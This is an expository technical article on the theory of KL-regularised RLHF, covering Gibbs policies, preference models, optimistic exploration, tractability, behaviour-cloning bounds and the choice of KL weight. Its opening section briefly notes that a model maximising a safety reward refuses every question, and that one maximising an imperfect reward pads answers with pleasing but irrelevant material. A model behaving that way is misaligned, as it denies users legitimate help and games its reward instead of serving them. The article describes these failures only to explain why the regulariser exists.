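# Optimistic planning in KL-regularised RLHF: what can be computed, and for which function classes

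## KL-regularised RLHF and what counts as tractable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare pairs of answers, a statistical model turns the comparisons into a numerical reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to increase that reward. Nearly every version of the method also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, called the reference policy. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It discourages the model from pursuing reward at the expense of useful answers. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that a model that simply maximises a safety reward tends to refuse every question, and that a model that maximises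 an imperfect reward learns to pad its answers with pleasing but irrelevant material.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a simplified form of the full RLHF pipeline. The learner first fits a policy to expert demonstrations by maximum likelihood (behaviour cloning). It then samples pairs of answers from the cloned policy, a person marks the better answer in each pair, and the learner fits a reward function to those marks. The last step is planning, where the learner looks for a policy that earns a lot of the fitted reward while staying close to the cloned policy.

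### The decision process

The usual model is an episodic Markov decision process with episodes of H steps. At step h the learner sees a state s, picks an action a and receives a reward r_h(s, a). The environment then draws the next state from a probability distribution that depends only on s and a. A policy π assigns a probability distribution over actions to each step and state. Its value V^π_h(s) is the expected total reward from step h onwards when the learner starts in s and follows π. Its Q-function Q^π_h(s, a) is the same expectation when the learner takes action a first and follows π afterwards.

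*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a special case of this model. The first state is the prompt, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and each later state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Each action simply adds one token to the text, so the next state is known in advance and involves no randomness, whereas a robot has to find out by trial how the floor affects its movement.

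One can also treat the episode as a single step in which the policy receives the prompt x, produces the whole response y, and gets one reward. Xiong and colleagues formulate RLHF this way, as a contextual bandit. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, note that the two descriptions are statistically equivalent because the transitions are known and deterministic. This equivalence applies only to sample complexity. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, the bandit has about 10^470 actions. The token-by-token description has only 50,000 actions per step, but it has a separate state for every possible beginning of a text, so the number of states is similarly large.

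### The objective and its solution

Write π₀ for the reference policy. The learner wants to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π, and λ > 0 is the KL weight. In a process with many steps the penalty is the trajectory KL, the sum of the per-step divergences averaged over trajectories of π. For text the two versions agree, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Anyone who goes to the papers should watch the symbols: Xie and colleagues and Foster and colleagues call the weight β, Xiong and colleagues call it η, and several later papers use η for the inverse, 1/λ. Only the last use of η appears below.

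This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt and write the objective as a sum over responses:

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − λ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ].

Since r(y) equals λ log exp(r(y)/λ), the reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies π₀(y). Now let Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) and let G(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z, which is a proper probability distribution because Z makes it sum to one. The objective becomes

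λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ G).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal. So the best policy is the Gibbs policy G, and the best attainable value is the log-partition value λ log Z. The identity also implies that any other policy π falls short of this value by exactly λ · KL(π ‖ G).

For example, three responses might have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 0.5 and 1. The reference policy then has an average reward of 0.25 and no KL penalty. For λ = 0.5, the factors exp(r/λ) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Weighting them by the reference probabilities gives terms of 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which sum to Z = 2.15 before rounding. Dividing each term by Z gives the middle row of the table.

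| KL weight λ | Gibbs probabilities | Average reward | Penalty paid | Value λ log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57, 0.31, 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

A large λ leaves the reference policy almost unchanged, and a small λ puts nearly all the probability on the best response. At λ = 0.5, a policy that always gives the third response, which is the best one, gets reward 1 but incurs a KL penalty of 0.5 · log 10 = 1.15. Its total is −0.15, which is worse than keeping the reference policy.

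With several steps the same calculation runs backwards from the end of the episode. Let V and Q without a superscript stand for the optimal regularised values. After the last step V is zero. At each earlier step,

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[V_{h+1}(next state)],
V_h(s) = λ log Σ π₀(a | s) exp(Q_h(s, a)/λ),

and the optimal policy at that step is proportional to π₀(a | s) exp(Q_h(s, a)/λ). For text the expectation drops out, since there is only one next state. Multiply the optimal token probabilities along a response and the intermediate values then cancel in pairs, which leaves π₀(y) exp((r(y) − V_1)/λ), where r(y) is the total reward of the response. That is the single-step Gibbs policy again.

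Writing down the Gibbs policy does not solve planning, because Z is a sum over all responses and no computer can add up 10^470 terms. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes the objective from the algorithms that approximate it, such as PPO, a policy-gradient method common in practice. PPO samples responses, scores them with the reward model and the KL penalty, and updates the policy in small steps. Theoretical work often assumes instead that the Gibbs policy can be computed. Xiong and colleagues postulate a "policy improvement oracle", a subroutine that returns the Gibbs policy for any given reward function, and discuss its practical implementation separately.

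### From rewards to preferences

People who compare answers do not report numbers, so the theory needs a link between comparisons and rewards. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a true reward and that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

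In the example above, the best response beats the worst with probability 0.73 and the middle one with probability 0.62. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Xiong and colleagues assume, no comparison is more lopsided than 73 to 27, so a single label gives little information about the rewards. The model also determines the rewards for each prompt only up to a constant, because adding the same number to every response's reward leaves the differences unchanged. The constant doesn't affect the Gibbs policy, because it multiplies the numerator and every term of Z by the same factor, which cancels.

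Many of the theorems assume that the learner observes a noisy reward directly instead of comparisons. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) defend this assumption in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* by pointing to reasoning models, where a checker can mark an answer right or wrong. They expect known techniques to extend their results to preferences.

### Optimism

So far we have taken the reward as given, but a learner has to estimate it from the responses it has tried. Suppose response A always gives a reward of 0.5, while response B gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so B is better on average. A learner tries each once and from then on picks whichever has the higher estimate. With probability 0.3, B gives 0 on its single trial, so its estimate stays at 0 and the learner picks A forever. More time doesn't help, because the learner never tries B again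 and so can't correct its estimate.

An optimistic learner ranks responses by the upper end of their confidence intervals. For illustration, let that be the average reward so far plus a bonus of 1/√n after n trials. After its unlucky start, B scores 0 + 1 = 1. A starts at 1.5 and falls to 0.95 after five trials, so the learner goes back to B. If B fails again, its score drops to 0.71, and A needs 24 trials in total to fall below that. The learner therefore checks B less often as the evidence against it grows, and the checks stop mattering if B is bad. The optimistic choice is useful either way, because the response is as good as hoped or the learner finds out that it isn't and the interval shrinks.

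The KL penalty alone does not guarantee efficient exploration. The Gibbs policy gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, so a regularised learner never rules out B, but it may take a very long time to sample it. Xie and colleagues prove this for Online DPO, which alternates between fitting a policy directly to the preferences collected so far and sampling new pairs from that policy, with nothing to encourage novelty. Even with just two responses, for λ below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy the method produces in the first ½ exp(1/(8λ)) rounds is at least 1/8 short of the optimum. For λ = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

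The cause is a reference policy that rarely gives the better response. If π₀ produces a response with probability exp(−1/(8λ)), then switching to it entirely incurs a penalty of λ · 1/(8λ) = 1/8, which a good reward easily exceeds. At λ = 0.01, however, sampling from π₀ produces that response only about four times in a million. So when λ is small enough to let the learner move far from π₀, the learner can't rely on samples from π₀ to find the better response.

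Optimism removes the exponential wait, at least as far as samples are concerned. Zhao and colleagues fit a reward function, add a bonus, and sample from the Gibbs policy of the inflated reward. They measure the result by regret, the sum over T rounds of the gap between the best J and the J of the policy in use, and they bound it by

O( η · d · log(N T) ), with η = 1/λ.

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is their eluder dimension, roughly the number of times a learner that has fitted all earlier inputs can still be wrong on a new one. The bound holds for any class of functions that contains the true reward (realizability), but it is useful only when d is small. Earlier analyses of the same objective gave regret of order √T. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the optimum now grows like 1/(λε) instead of 1/ε². The improvement comes from the identity above,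 because an error in the reward causes a loss of λ · KL(π ‖ G), which grows with the square of the error. The improvement fades as λ shrinks, and once λ is below ε the older rate is better, ignoring constants.

### Samples, running time and oracles

A bound of this sort measures sample complexity, the number of rounds, labels or episodes, regardless of how long each round takes to compute. Running time is the total number of elementary operations, which should grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Foster and colleagues therefore count queries to the source of rewards separately from draws from the language model. Online DPO makes two draws per round, so it makes no more draws than queries, yet it can need exponentially many labels. Theoretical work more often has the opposite problem. Foster and colleagues write that methods that explore actively need few labels, but that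 the most general forms cannot be run efficiently, and the versions adapted to language models either enumerate all responses or minimise a non-convex objective with no known efficient procedure.

Much of the literature compromises between the two. An analysis may assume an oracle, a subroutine that solves some subproblem, and count only the calls to it without counting the computation inside it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (2026) describes this as the common way to separate the statistical question from the computational one. In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the results of Zhao and colleagues to the case where the true reward lies outside the class. They assume oracles that perform the regression and compute the bonuses, and they write, "Our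 guarantees are statistical under this oracle model." Titles are a poor guide to whether an algorithm is computationally efficient. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) assumes a learner that is "tractable (not necessarily efficient)" and has several oracles, including one that returns the equilibrium of a regularised game between two policies.

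How useful such a guarantee is depends on the oracle. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) proposes that an oracle should be reasonably easy to approximate in practice and should have an efficient implementation for tabular and linear classes without further assumptions. Least-squares regression meets this test, since linear algebra solves it exactly for linear functions and gradient descent works reasonably well for neural networks. Global optimism fails it. A globally optimistic learner searches all value functions consistent with its data for the most favourable one, and according to *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026), this search is a non-convex problem that is intractable even in the linear case. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) raises a similar objection to a recent method for general classes,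 whose constrained-planning oracle it ranks as the strongest kind of optimisation oracle.

Tractability also depends on the number of oracle calls. For tabular models with S states and A actions, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* cites an algorithm that needs on the order of H S² A log log T calls to a policy-optimisation oracle. This number grows very slowly with T, but in text generation S counts all possible beginnings of a text, which makes the number of calls impractically large.

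Finite and linear models have both sample and running-time guarantees. The planners in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* need on the order of H⁵S²A/(λε) episodes in finite models and H⁵d²/(λε) in linear ones, where d is now the number of features. In the finite case, planning is a backward pass over a table and takes about S²AH operations per episode. In the linear case, the sample bound doesn't depend on A, but the running time still does, because computing the log-partition value requires summing over actions.

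For a general function class, such as a set of neural networks, Zhao and colleagues bound the number of samples needed but not the computation. Their algorithm still has to fit a function by least squares over the whole class, find how far two functions that both fit the data can disagree at a new input, and call a "planning oracle" for the resulting Gibbs policy. It remains open whether any algorithm can come within ε of the best J for such a class with polynomially many samples and in polynomial time, or, failing that, with polynomially many calls to an oracle that passes the test above. Approximating the hard steps of the optimistic algorithm can't settle this question. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* observes that computationally efficient algorithms in this field often borrow the idea of a statistical method but behave differently from it, so each needs a new analysis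 of how many samples it uses.

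## Learning the reference policy from expert demonstrations

For language models, the reference policy usually comes from fine-tuning on answers that people wrote. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* treats this stage as behaviour cloning and bounds the distance between the cloned policy and the expert after N demonstrations. The bound has the form that the planning stage requires, but some of its assumptions are more realistic for a simulated robot than for a group of human writers.

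### The expert and the policy class

The learner receives N complete, independent trajectories of states and actions, without rewards, all generated by a fixed expert policy π^E. The expert may be stochastic, and its expected reward is within ε_E of the optimum.

The proof assumes independent demonstrations from a fixed expert because it estimates expectations under the expert by averaging over the data. A pool of writers can satisfy this assumption if each prompt goes to a random writer. The state in text generation contains the whole text so far, so the pool behaves like one policy whose next-token probabilities average over the writers, with more weight on those who are likely to have produced that text. The assumption fails if the instructions to the writers change partway through data collection, or if a few people write most of the answers and copy from their own earlier ones. The guarantee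 covers only the kinds of prompts the writers received.

The gap ε_E averages over writers of uneven quality. If half the writers are perfect and the other half lose 0.2 in reward, ε_E is 0.1. Its value is unknown for real data, because measuring it would require the true reward and the best possible answers. The cloning theorem doesn't use ε_E, but at the planning stage it adds in full to the final error, and more demonstrations from the same writers don't reduce it.

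The remaining assumptions concern the class of candidate policies at each step, which must have a finite covering dimension d_F. This means that, for some constant C, about (C/u)^d_F representatives suffice to approximate every policy in the class to within u in every probability. The clone depends on the data, so a bound for one policy fixed in advance would not apply to it. With finitely many representatives, one bound can hold for all of them at once. A table with S states and A actions has d_F = SA. For a neural network, d_F is of the order of the number of weights, which is billions in a large language model, so the bound is vacuous for any realistic N.

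Every policy in the class must also give every action probability at least γ > 0. Without this lower bound, the KL divergence could be infinite, because the clone could give zero probability to an action the expert sometimes takes. But an expert who never takes some action can't belong to such a class, so the paper requires only that the class contain a smoothed expert, (1−κ)π^E(a|s) + κ/A, which follows the expert with probability 1−κ and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random.

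Even light smoothing damages long text. At κ = 0.01, a smoothed policy has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one random token in a 100-token answer. The paper sets κ = A/(N+A), so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, reducing κ to 0.01 takes about five million demonstrations.

For linear MDPs, a further assumption is that, up to normalisation, log π^E(a|s) is linear in the known features of the state and action, with a weight vector of norm at most B. One natural example is the optimal policy of a linear MDP with a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. An expert who always takes the action with the highest linear score would be a more obvious choice, but that policy is almost impossible to recover from data because a tiny change in the weights can switch the action.

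A language model's last layer also computes scores that are linear in the features below it, but this gives no reason to expect that features chosen in advance capture how people write. The limit on the weights is also a problem because, with features of length at most 1, it gives every token a probability of at least e^(−2B)/A after every beginning, including tokens that no writer would put there.

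### The cloning theorem

The clone π^BC minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations, plus an optional regulariser with values between 0 and M at each step. Let K_h be the KL divergence from expert to clone at step h, averaged over the states that the expert reaches. With π^{E,κ} for the smoothed expert, it splits into two parts:

K_h = E[log(π^{E,κ} / π^BC)] + E[log(π^E / π^{E,κ})].

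The second part is the price of smoothing and is at most κ/(1−κ). For the first part, the proof uses the fact that the smoothed expert is in the class. The clone is the best fit in that class, so on the demonstrations the first log-ratio averages at most M/N. It remains to bound the difference between this average and its expectation, which depends on the variance of the log-ratio. Because of the floor, the variance is at most about log(e²/γ) · K_h, so the noise shrinks as the clone approaches the expert. Leaving out the smoothing terms, this gives

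K_h ≤ √(a K_h / N) + b/N,

where a and b are proportional to d_F up to logarithms, and b also includes M. Since √(a K_h / N) is at most K_h/2 + a/(2N), it follows that K_h ≤ (a + 2b)/N. If the variance stayed constant instead, the error would be of order 1/√N.

Summing over the H steps gives the theorem. With probability at least 1−δ,

KL_traj(π^E ‖ π^BC) ≤ (6 d_F H L + 2HM)/N + 18Hκ/(1−κ),

where L is a product of two logarithmic factors. (The printed theorem lacks the H in the last term, but the proof and both corollaries have it.)

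In finite models the bound is of order SAH/N. In linear models it is of order dH/N, plus a term 18AH/N. With A = 50,000 tokens and H = 100 steps, that term is 90 million divided by N. It comes from the choice κ = A/(N+A). The general theorem also allows κ = 1/N, which reduces the term to about 18H/N and leaves A only inside logarithms.

A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can improve on SAH/N in finite models by more than logarithmic factors. These bounds describe only how the error scales, and their constants are enormous. For 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, at 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound is 291 after 1,000 demonstrations and drops below 1 only at about 750,000. At a million demonstrations the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of several million, so the theorem is unsuitable for deciding how many demonstrations to buy.

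In a finite model the clone has a closed form. The regulariser there is the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over all states and actions, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary observation of every action in every state. The minimiser is

π^BC_h(a|s) = (count of a in s at step h + 1) / (visits to s at step h + A).

Suppose a state has 4 actions, and in 16 visits the expert chose the first action 14 times and the second twice. The clone's probabilities are then 15/20, 3/20, 1/20 and 1/20, or 75, 15, 5 and 5 per cent. Plain maximum likelihood would give 87.5, 12.5, 0 and 0. If the expert's true probabilities are 85, 14, 1 and 0 per cent, the smoothed clone has a KL divergence of 0.08, while the plain one has an infinite divergence because it gives zero probability to the third action, which the expert sometimes takes. In a state without visits, the formula returns the uniform distribution. The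 formula works for small models but not for text generation, where almost every state has been visited once or never. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the token observed in a single visit gets a probability of only 2/50,001.

Computing this clone takes one pass over the data. The paper's linear class mixes a uniform component into a log-linear policy, which makes maximum likelihood fitting non-convex in the weights. Without that component, the problem would be convex. For general classes, the theorem assumes an oracle that finds the exact minimiser. Gradient descent on a neural network approximates that oracle, but without a guarantee.

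### Why a good return is not enough

A reference policy whose expected reward is close to the expert's is not enough for a learner that plans with the KL penalty. Suppose the expert always gives answer A, with reward 0.9, and the reference policy always gives answer B, with reward 0.8. Their expected rewards differ by only 0.1, but any policy that ever gives A has an infinite penalty, so the planner's expected reward stays at 0.8 however good its reward model is.

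When KL_traj(π^E ‖ π^BC) is small, the planner can afford to imitate the expert. Let π^RL be a policy within ε_RL of the best regularised value. The expert's own regularised value is V(π^E) − λ · KL_traj(π^E ‖ π^BC), and the best policy does at least as well. The penalty on π^RL is never negative, so dropping it leaves

V(π^RL) ≥ V(π^E) − λ · KL_traj(π^E ‖ π^BC) − ε_RL.

With the expert's gap ε_E included, π^RL is at most ε_E + ε_RL + λ · KL_traj(π^E ‖ π^BC) below the optimum. Errors in a learned reward add to this. The direction of the divergence matters, and maximum likelihood controls the direction in this bound because its expected loss is KL_traj(π^E ‖ π^BC) plus the expert's entropy, which is constant.

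The clone alone has a weaker guarantee. By Pinsker's inequality, its return is within H · √(KL/2) of the expert's. With one step and a divergence of 0.02, the clone's reward could be 0.1 below the expert's. After planning with λ = 0.1, the corresponding term is 0.1 · 0.02 = 0.002.

### Away from the demonstrations

The trajectory KL in the theorem averages over states that the expert visits, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the clone in the other states that an exploring learner will reach. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that neural-network clones become more confident in unfamiliar states, when they should become less confident. In their simulated robot control tasks, an action is a vector of real numbers, and the clone is a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance come from a neural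 network. Maximum likelihood fits the variance only at the demonstrated states, and elsewhere the variance collapsed towards zero during training.

The KL penalty then becomes very steep. For one action dimension, it contains the term (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²), where μ is the learner's mean and μ₀ and σ₀² are the clone's mean and variance. When the means are 0.1 apart, this term is 0.5 for a variance of 0.01 and 5 for a variance of 0.001. Its gradient also grows in proportion to 1/σ₀². The penalty therefore pulls the learner strongly towards the clone's mean in the states where that mean is a poor estimate.

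To isolate the effect of the clone's variance, Rudner and colleagues fixed its mean function at one that achieves 60 per cent of optimal performance and set the variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. On standard locomotion tasks, the smaller variances produced larger penalties and gradients, and the learner's returns stalled or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused arithmetic overflow. Neither entropy regularisation during cloning nor averaging over several networks prevented the variance from collapsing.

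To fix this, they replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. They tested it on a task where a simulated hand opens a door, with 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success. The learner reached a stable 90 per cent success rate within 100,000 interactions, while AWAC, the strongest earlier method, needed four times as many.

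A further experiment on the door task supports their explanation. The clones all had the same mean function, which achieved about 80 per cent success, and differed only in their variance. With variances from neural networks, the learner never got above 20 per cent, while with the Gaussian process it reached nearly 100 per cent. The network variances already had a floor of about 0.01, which stops the penalty from blowing up. But the variance also has to rise away from the demonstrations, or the penalty keeps pulling the learner towards the clone's poor predictions there.

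These results don't contradict the inequality for π^RL above. The expert stays near its own states, where the clone is accurate, so imitating the expert still incurs only a small KL penalty. But the inequality assumes that the learner gets within ε_RL of the best regularised value, and exploding gradients can make that hard even when the reference policy meets the statistical condition.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to text. A distribution over tokens has no variance that can shrink to zero, and with a floor γ on its probabilities, the log-ratio for one token can't exceed log(1/γ). A language model could still be overconfident on prompts unlike those in its demonstrations, and the penalty would then keep the learner close to bad answers, but experiments on robot control can't show whether this happens. The remedy would also be hard to apply to text, because each evaluation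 of the Gaussian process takes time quadratic in the number of data points. With 15,000 points, the time for one epoch of training on a locomotion task rose from 12 to 47 seconds, and a fine-tuning set can contain millions of tokens.

### General policy classes and misspecification

The cloning theorem has a factor of H because it fits a separate policy at each step. A language model, however, uses the same weights at every position. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse maximum likelihood for any finite policy class Π that contains the expert, with or without shared weights. Their analysis needs no floor or smoothing, and it compares the clone only with the expert, who may be far from optimal.

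The squared Hellinger distance measures how close the clone is to the expert. It is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all trajectories, where P and Q are the trajectory probabilities under the two policies. It never exceeds 2, even when the KL divergence is infinite. With probability at least 1−δ, the clone's distance from the expert is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N. This bound depends on the horizon only through the size of Π.

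For a deterministic expert, the loss of return is then at most 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/N, where R is the largest possible total reward. Older analyses had an additional factor of H because they counted errors step by step and assumed that an early mistake could lose all the reward after it. Foster, Block and Misra instead use the probability that the clone and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode. A disagreement reduces the return by at most R, however early it occurs. Both policies follow the same path until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether the clone or the expert generates the episode.

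The rate is worse when the expert is stochastic, as human writers are. The loss is of order √(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/N) plus a term that shrinks like 1/N up to logarithms, where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected reward and is at most R². A lower bound shows that the square root is unavoidable in general. The planner could improve on this, because its own loss from imperfect cloning, λ · KL_traj(π^E ‖ π^BC), can shrink like 1/N.

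A small Hellinger distance does not by itself bound that KL term. If the clone assigns zero probability to a response that the expert gives 1 per cent of the time, the squared Hellinger distance can be as small as about 0.01 while the KL divergence is infinite. With a floor γ on every token's probability, the ratio of two trajectory probabilities is at most γ^(−H), and a standard inequality bounds the KL divergence by (2 + H log(1/γ)) times the squared Hellinger distance, which reintroduces the factor H. The combined bound is of order H log|Π|/N up to logarithms, much like that of *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, but it also holds for policies with shared weights. The newer theory's bounds without H apply to returns, so a designer who needs a small trajectory KL cannot rely on them.

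In their experiments, Foster, Block and Misra trained clones with the same architecture as the expert, which guarantees that the policy class contains the expert. On a simulated walker and an Atari game, with total reward scaled to a fixed range, longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss. But on a small language task, in which the model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length. They attribute this to the expert, since longer sequences need a more complex policy and therefore a larger class. Real text may well behave the same way.

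All of these results assume that the class contains the expert, or at least its smoothed version. When it doesn't, the consequences depend on how one measures the mismatch. If the expert is deterministic and the best policy in the class errs on a fraction ε_apx of the steps, the guarantee for cloning by classification error contains a term R · H · ε_apx, which is tight in general. With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 tokens, this term equals R, the whole range of the reward.

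Foster, Block and Misra also prove a bound for maximum likelihood with R · ε_apx and no H, but it requires ε_apx to be the χ² divergence between whole trajectories. This is the average of P/Q under the expert, minus 1, where P and Q are the trajectory distributions of the expert and the best policy in the class. This measure is much stricter. If the χ² divergence is 0.01 per token and the tokens are independent, it reaches 1.01^100 − 1 ≈ 1.7 over 100 tokens, so the bound still depends on the horizon through ε_apx.

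The proof of the KL bound requires the clone to fit the data at least as well as the smoothed expert, which is no longer guaranteed under misspecification. One can instead compare the clone with the best policy in the class, but this adds that policy's divergence from the expert to the bound, and more demonstrations do not remove it.

The usual proposal for correcting such errors is to query the expert during training. The expert marks what it would have done in each state the learner reaches. For text, writers would continue the model's own drafts. Foster, Block and Misra prove that, when the class contains the expert, querying does not in general improve the dependence on H for policies with shared weights. They also construct a two-step problem where it helps greatly. In it, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, and the second action can repair any first one.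 A learner that only sees demonstrations has to learn the pattern, but querying the expert lets it learn just the repair. Human writing also varies a lot in wording, with little effect on quality, and a clone that must be close in KL has to learn all of this variation.

### Taking the reference policy as given

Much of the theory doesn't address these questions. Xiong and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues all take π₀ as given and assume nothing about an expert or how π₀ was produced. They aim for the best value of J for that π₀. This suits a developer who already has a fine-tuned model and doesn't know how good the writers of its demonstrations were.

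The drawback is that a policy with a good J may still perform poorly. Suppose one response is worth 1, all others are worth 0, and π₀ gives the good one with probability one in a million. For λ = 0.1, the Gibbs policy maximises J, at about 0.002, but gives the good response only 2.2 per cent of the time. The demonstration assumptions exclude this case, because a π₀ close in KL to a near-optimal expert must give good responses a reasonable probability. Analyses without an expert often assume coverage instead, a direct condition on how much probability π₀ gives to good responses. Some methods also use the demonstrations to restart episodes from states in the dataset.

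The two approaches are compatible. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* points out that the bound ε_E + ε_RL + λ · KL_traj(π^E ‖ π^BC) holds with any reference policy in place of the clone, provided that it is close to some near-optimal policy. A developer could therefore skip the cloning theorem and try to measure the divergence directly. The log-loss on held-out demonstrations estimates the divergence plus the writers' unknown entropy, so a developer can use it to tell which of two fine-tuned models is closer to the writers, but not how close either is. The quality gap ε_E also remains unknown.

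## Fitting the reward and choosing the KL weight

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* uses the cloned policy π^BC twice. The learner first samples pairs of trajectories from it for people to compare, and later penalises the planned policy for diverging from it. People give all their judgements in one batch before planning starts, which suits slow and expensive feedback. The planner then explores the environment without seeing rewards and uses the fitted reward instead.

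### The KL weight when the reward is known

Suppose for now that the planner knows the true reward. Write K for KL_traj(π^E ‖ π^BC), the divergence that the cloning theorem bounds, and V* for the optimal return. Since the planner could always imitate the expert for a penalty of λK, the previous section's bound on the loss of its policy π^RL reads

V* − V(π^RL) ≤ ε_E + ε_RL + λK,

where ε_E is the expert's gap and ε_RL is the planning error.

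The paper writes K in this bound as ε_KL², where ε_KL is a cloning error, because differences in probability scale with the square root of a KL divergence.

On its own the bound favours λ = 0, but a small λ makes planning expensive, since the number of episodes grows like 1/(λ ε_RL). Fix the total b = ε_RL + λK. The designer then wants λ · ε_RL to be as large as possible, and this is the product of λK and ε_RL, divided by K. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the best choice is

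λ = ε_RL / K,

and the final loss is at most ε_E + 2ε_RL. For K = 0.02 and ε_RL = 0.01, this gives λ = 0.5 and a loss of at most ε_E + 0.02.

In a finite model, K is at most of order SAH/N after N demonstrations, so the recommended λ is of order Nε/(SAH) for a target error ε. Doubling the demonstrations doubles λ and halves the number of planning episodes. A designer can't measure K and has to use its upper bound, which is far too high in practice, so the resulting λ is too small. If the reward is known, this smaller λ requires extra episodes but does not weaken the guarantee.

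### Maximum likelihood for the reward

To collect a preference, the learner runs the clone twice from the same initial state and a person picks the better trajectory. The fitted reward r̂ maximises

Σ log σ( r(preferred trajectory) − r(rejected trajectory) )

over a class of reward functions, where r(trajectory) is the sum of the rewards at its H steps. If the rewards are linear in known features, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two trajectories' features. The problem is concave, so standard methods solve it in polynomial time. The same holds for a table of SAH unknown rewards. For a neural network, the theory assumes an oracle that finds the exact maximum. Collecting the pairs needs no optimisation at all, whereas an earlier two-stage method without demonstrations had to solve a non-convex problem at this point.

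With N_pref comparisons, the squared error in the predicted preference probabilities is of order SAH/N_pref in finite models and dH/N_pref in linear ones, up to logarithms. This error is averaged over pairs from the clone, so it can still be large on trajectories that the clone rarely produces.

The planner needs accurate rewards, and how accurately they can be recovered from preference probabilities depends on the slope of σ. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total rewards of two H-step trajectories can differ by up to H. Let ζ be the inverse of the smallest slope of σ between −H and H. For H = 5, the slope at 5 is 0.0066, so ζ is about 150. A person prefers the better trajectory 98.2 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 4 and 99.3 per cent of the time when they differ by 5, so it takes many labels to tell these two cases apart. In general ζ grows like e^H. Dependence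 on this factor is unavoidable for some distributions of trajectories, though some online methods escape it.

Comparisons determine the rewards only up to a constant, so the relevant measure of error is v, the variance of r* − r̂ under the clone, where r* is the true reward. This variance is zero when r̂ is off by the same amount everywhere.

### The data conditions

With a fitted reward, the loss bound becomes

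V* − V(π^RL) ≤ 3(ε_E + ε_RL) + 9v/H + (λ + 4H)K, provided that λ ≥ H.

To reach a total error of ε, the RLHF corollary assumes that the expert is within ε/15 of optimal and sets ε_RL to ε/15. It also requires enough data to bring 9v/H, λK and 4HK down to ε/5 each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this means N ≥ H²D/ε demonstrations and N_pref ≥ ζD/ε preferences, where D is SA in finite models and d in linear ones.

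Consider a model with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, and a target of ε = 0.1, which is 2 per cent of the largest possible return.

| Requirement | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's gap, at most | ε/15 | 0.0067 |
| Demonstrations | H²SA/ε | 10,000 |
| Preferences | ζSA/ε | about 60,000 |
| KL weight λ | Nε/(SAH) | 5 |

These numbers show only how the requirements scale. When the cloning theorem's constants and logarithms are included, the demonstration condition alone requires about 1.6 billion demonstrations at 95 per cent confidence.

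The printed condition on the number of preferences contains ζ, but the theorem behind it contains ζ², which would raise the number needed in the example to about 9 million. For the Bradley–Terry model, a small change to the proof recovers the printed condition. The likelihood argument first bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the true and predicted preference, then weakens this to a bound on probabilities. The first bound can be used directly. An error of Δ in a reward difference changes the squared Hellinger distance by about σ′Δ²/4, where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid, so bounding Δ² requires dividing by the slope only once, and 60,000 preferences is the right order of magnitude.

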